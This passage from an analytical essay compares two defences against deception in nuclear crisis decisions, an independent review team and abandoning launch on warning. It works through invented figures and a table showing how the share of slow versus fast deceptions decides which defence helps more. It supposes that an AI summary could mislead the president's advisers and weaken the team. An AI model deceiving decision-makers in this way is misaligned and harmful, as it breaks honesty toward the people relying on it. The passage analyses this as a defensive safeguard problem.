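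The second team would delay a decision by a few hours in a crisis that lasts for days, and would leave all 1,000 warheads ready. If the country gave up launch on warning, it could lose the 400 warheads in silos, or 40% of its force, in an enemy attack.

Suppose that some dangerous deceptions work slowly, through days of misleading briefings, and the rest work quickly, through a false missile warning. The second team catches half of the slow ones but has no time to catch any fast ones. Giving up launch on warning stops all the fast ones but none of the slow ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the proportion of slow to fast deceptions determines which change stops more of them.

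| Slow deceptions, out of 100 | Stopped by the second team | Stopped by giving up launch on warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 10 |
| 67 | about 33 | 33 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 90 |

If *s* is the share of deceptions that work slowly, the second team stops more deceptions when 0.5*s* > 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above two-thirds. Nobody knows the real share. Many analysts expect that a nuclear war would grow out of a conventional one, which suggests that slow deceptions deserve more attention than they usually get, but doesn't establish that their share is above two-thirds.

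The second team would be worth having at any of these shares because it costs so little. Giving up launch on warning is a harder decision. It depends on how likely a real attack is, how much worse a wrongful launch would be than the loss of the silo missiles, and whether the submarines would survive. A country that did both would stop 55 of the 100 deceptions in the top row of the table and 95 in the bottom row.

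The second team's result depends heavily on its independence. If its members first read the same AI summary as the president's advisers, they might catch only 10% of the slow deceptions instead of half. The team would then stop more deceptions than the other measure only if slow deceptions made up more than 91% of the total. To avoid this, the team would have to finish its own assessment before seeing the summary.
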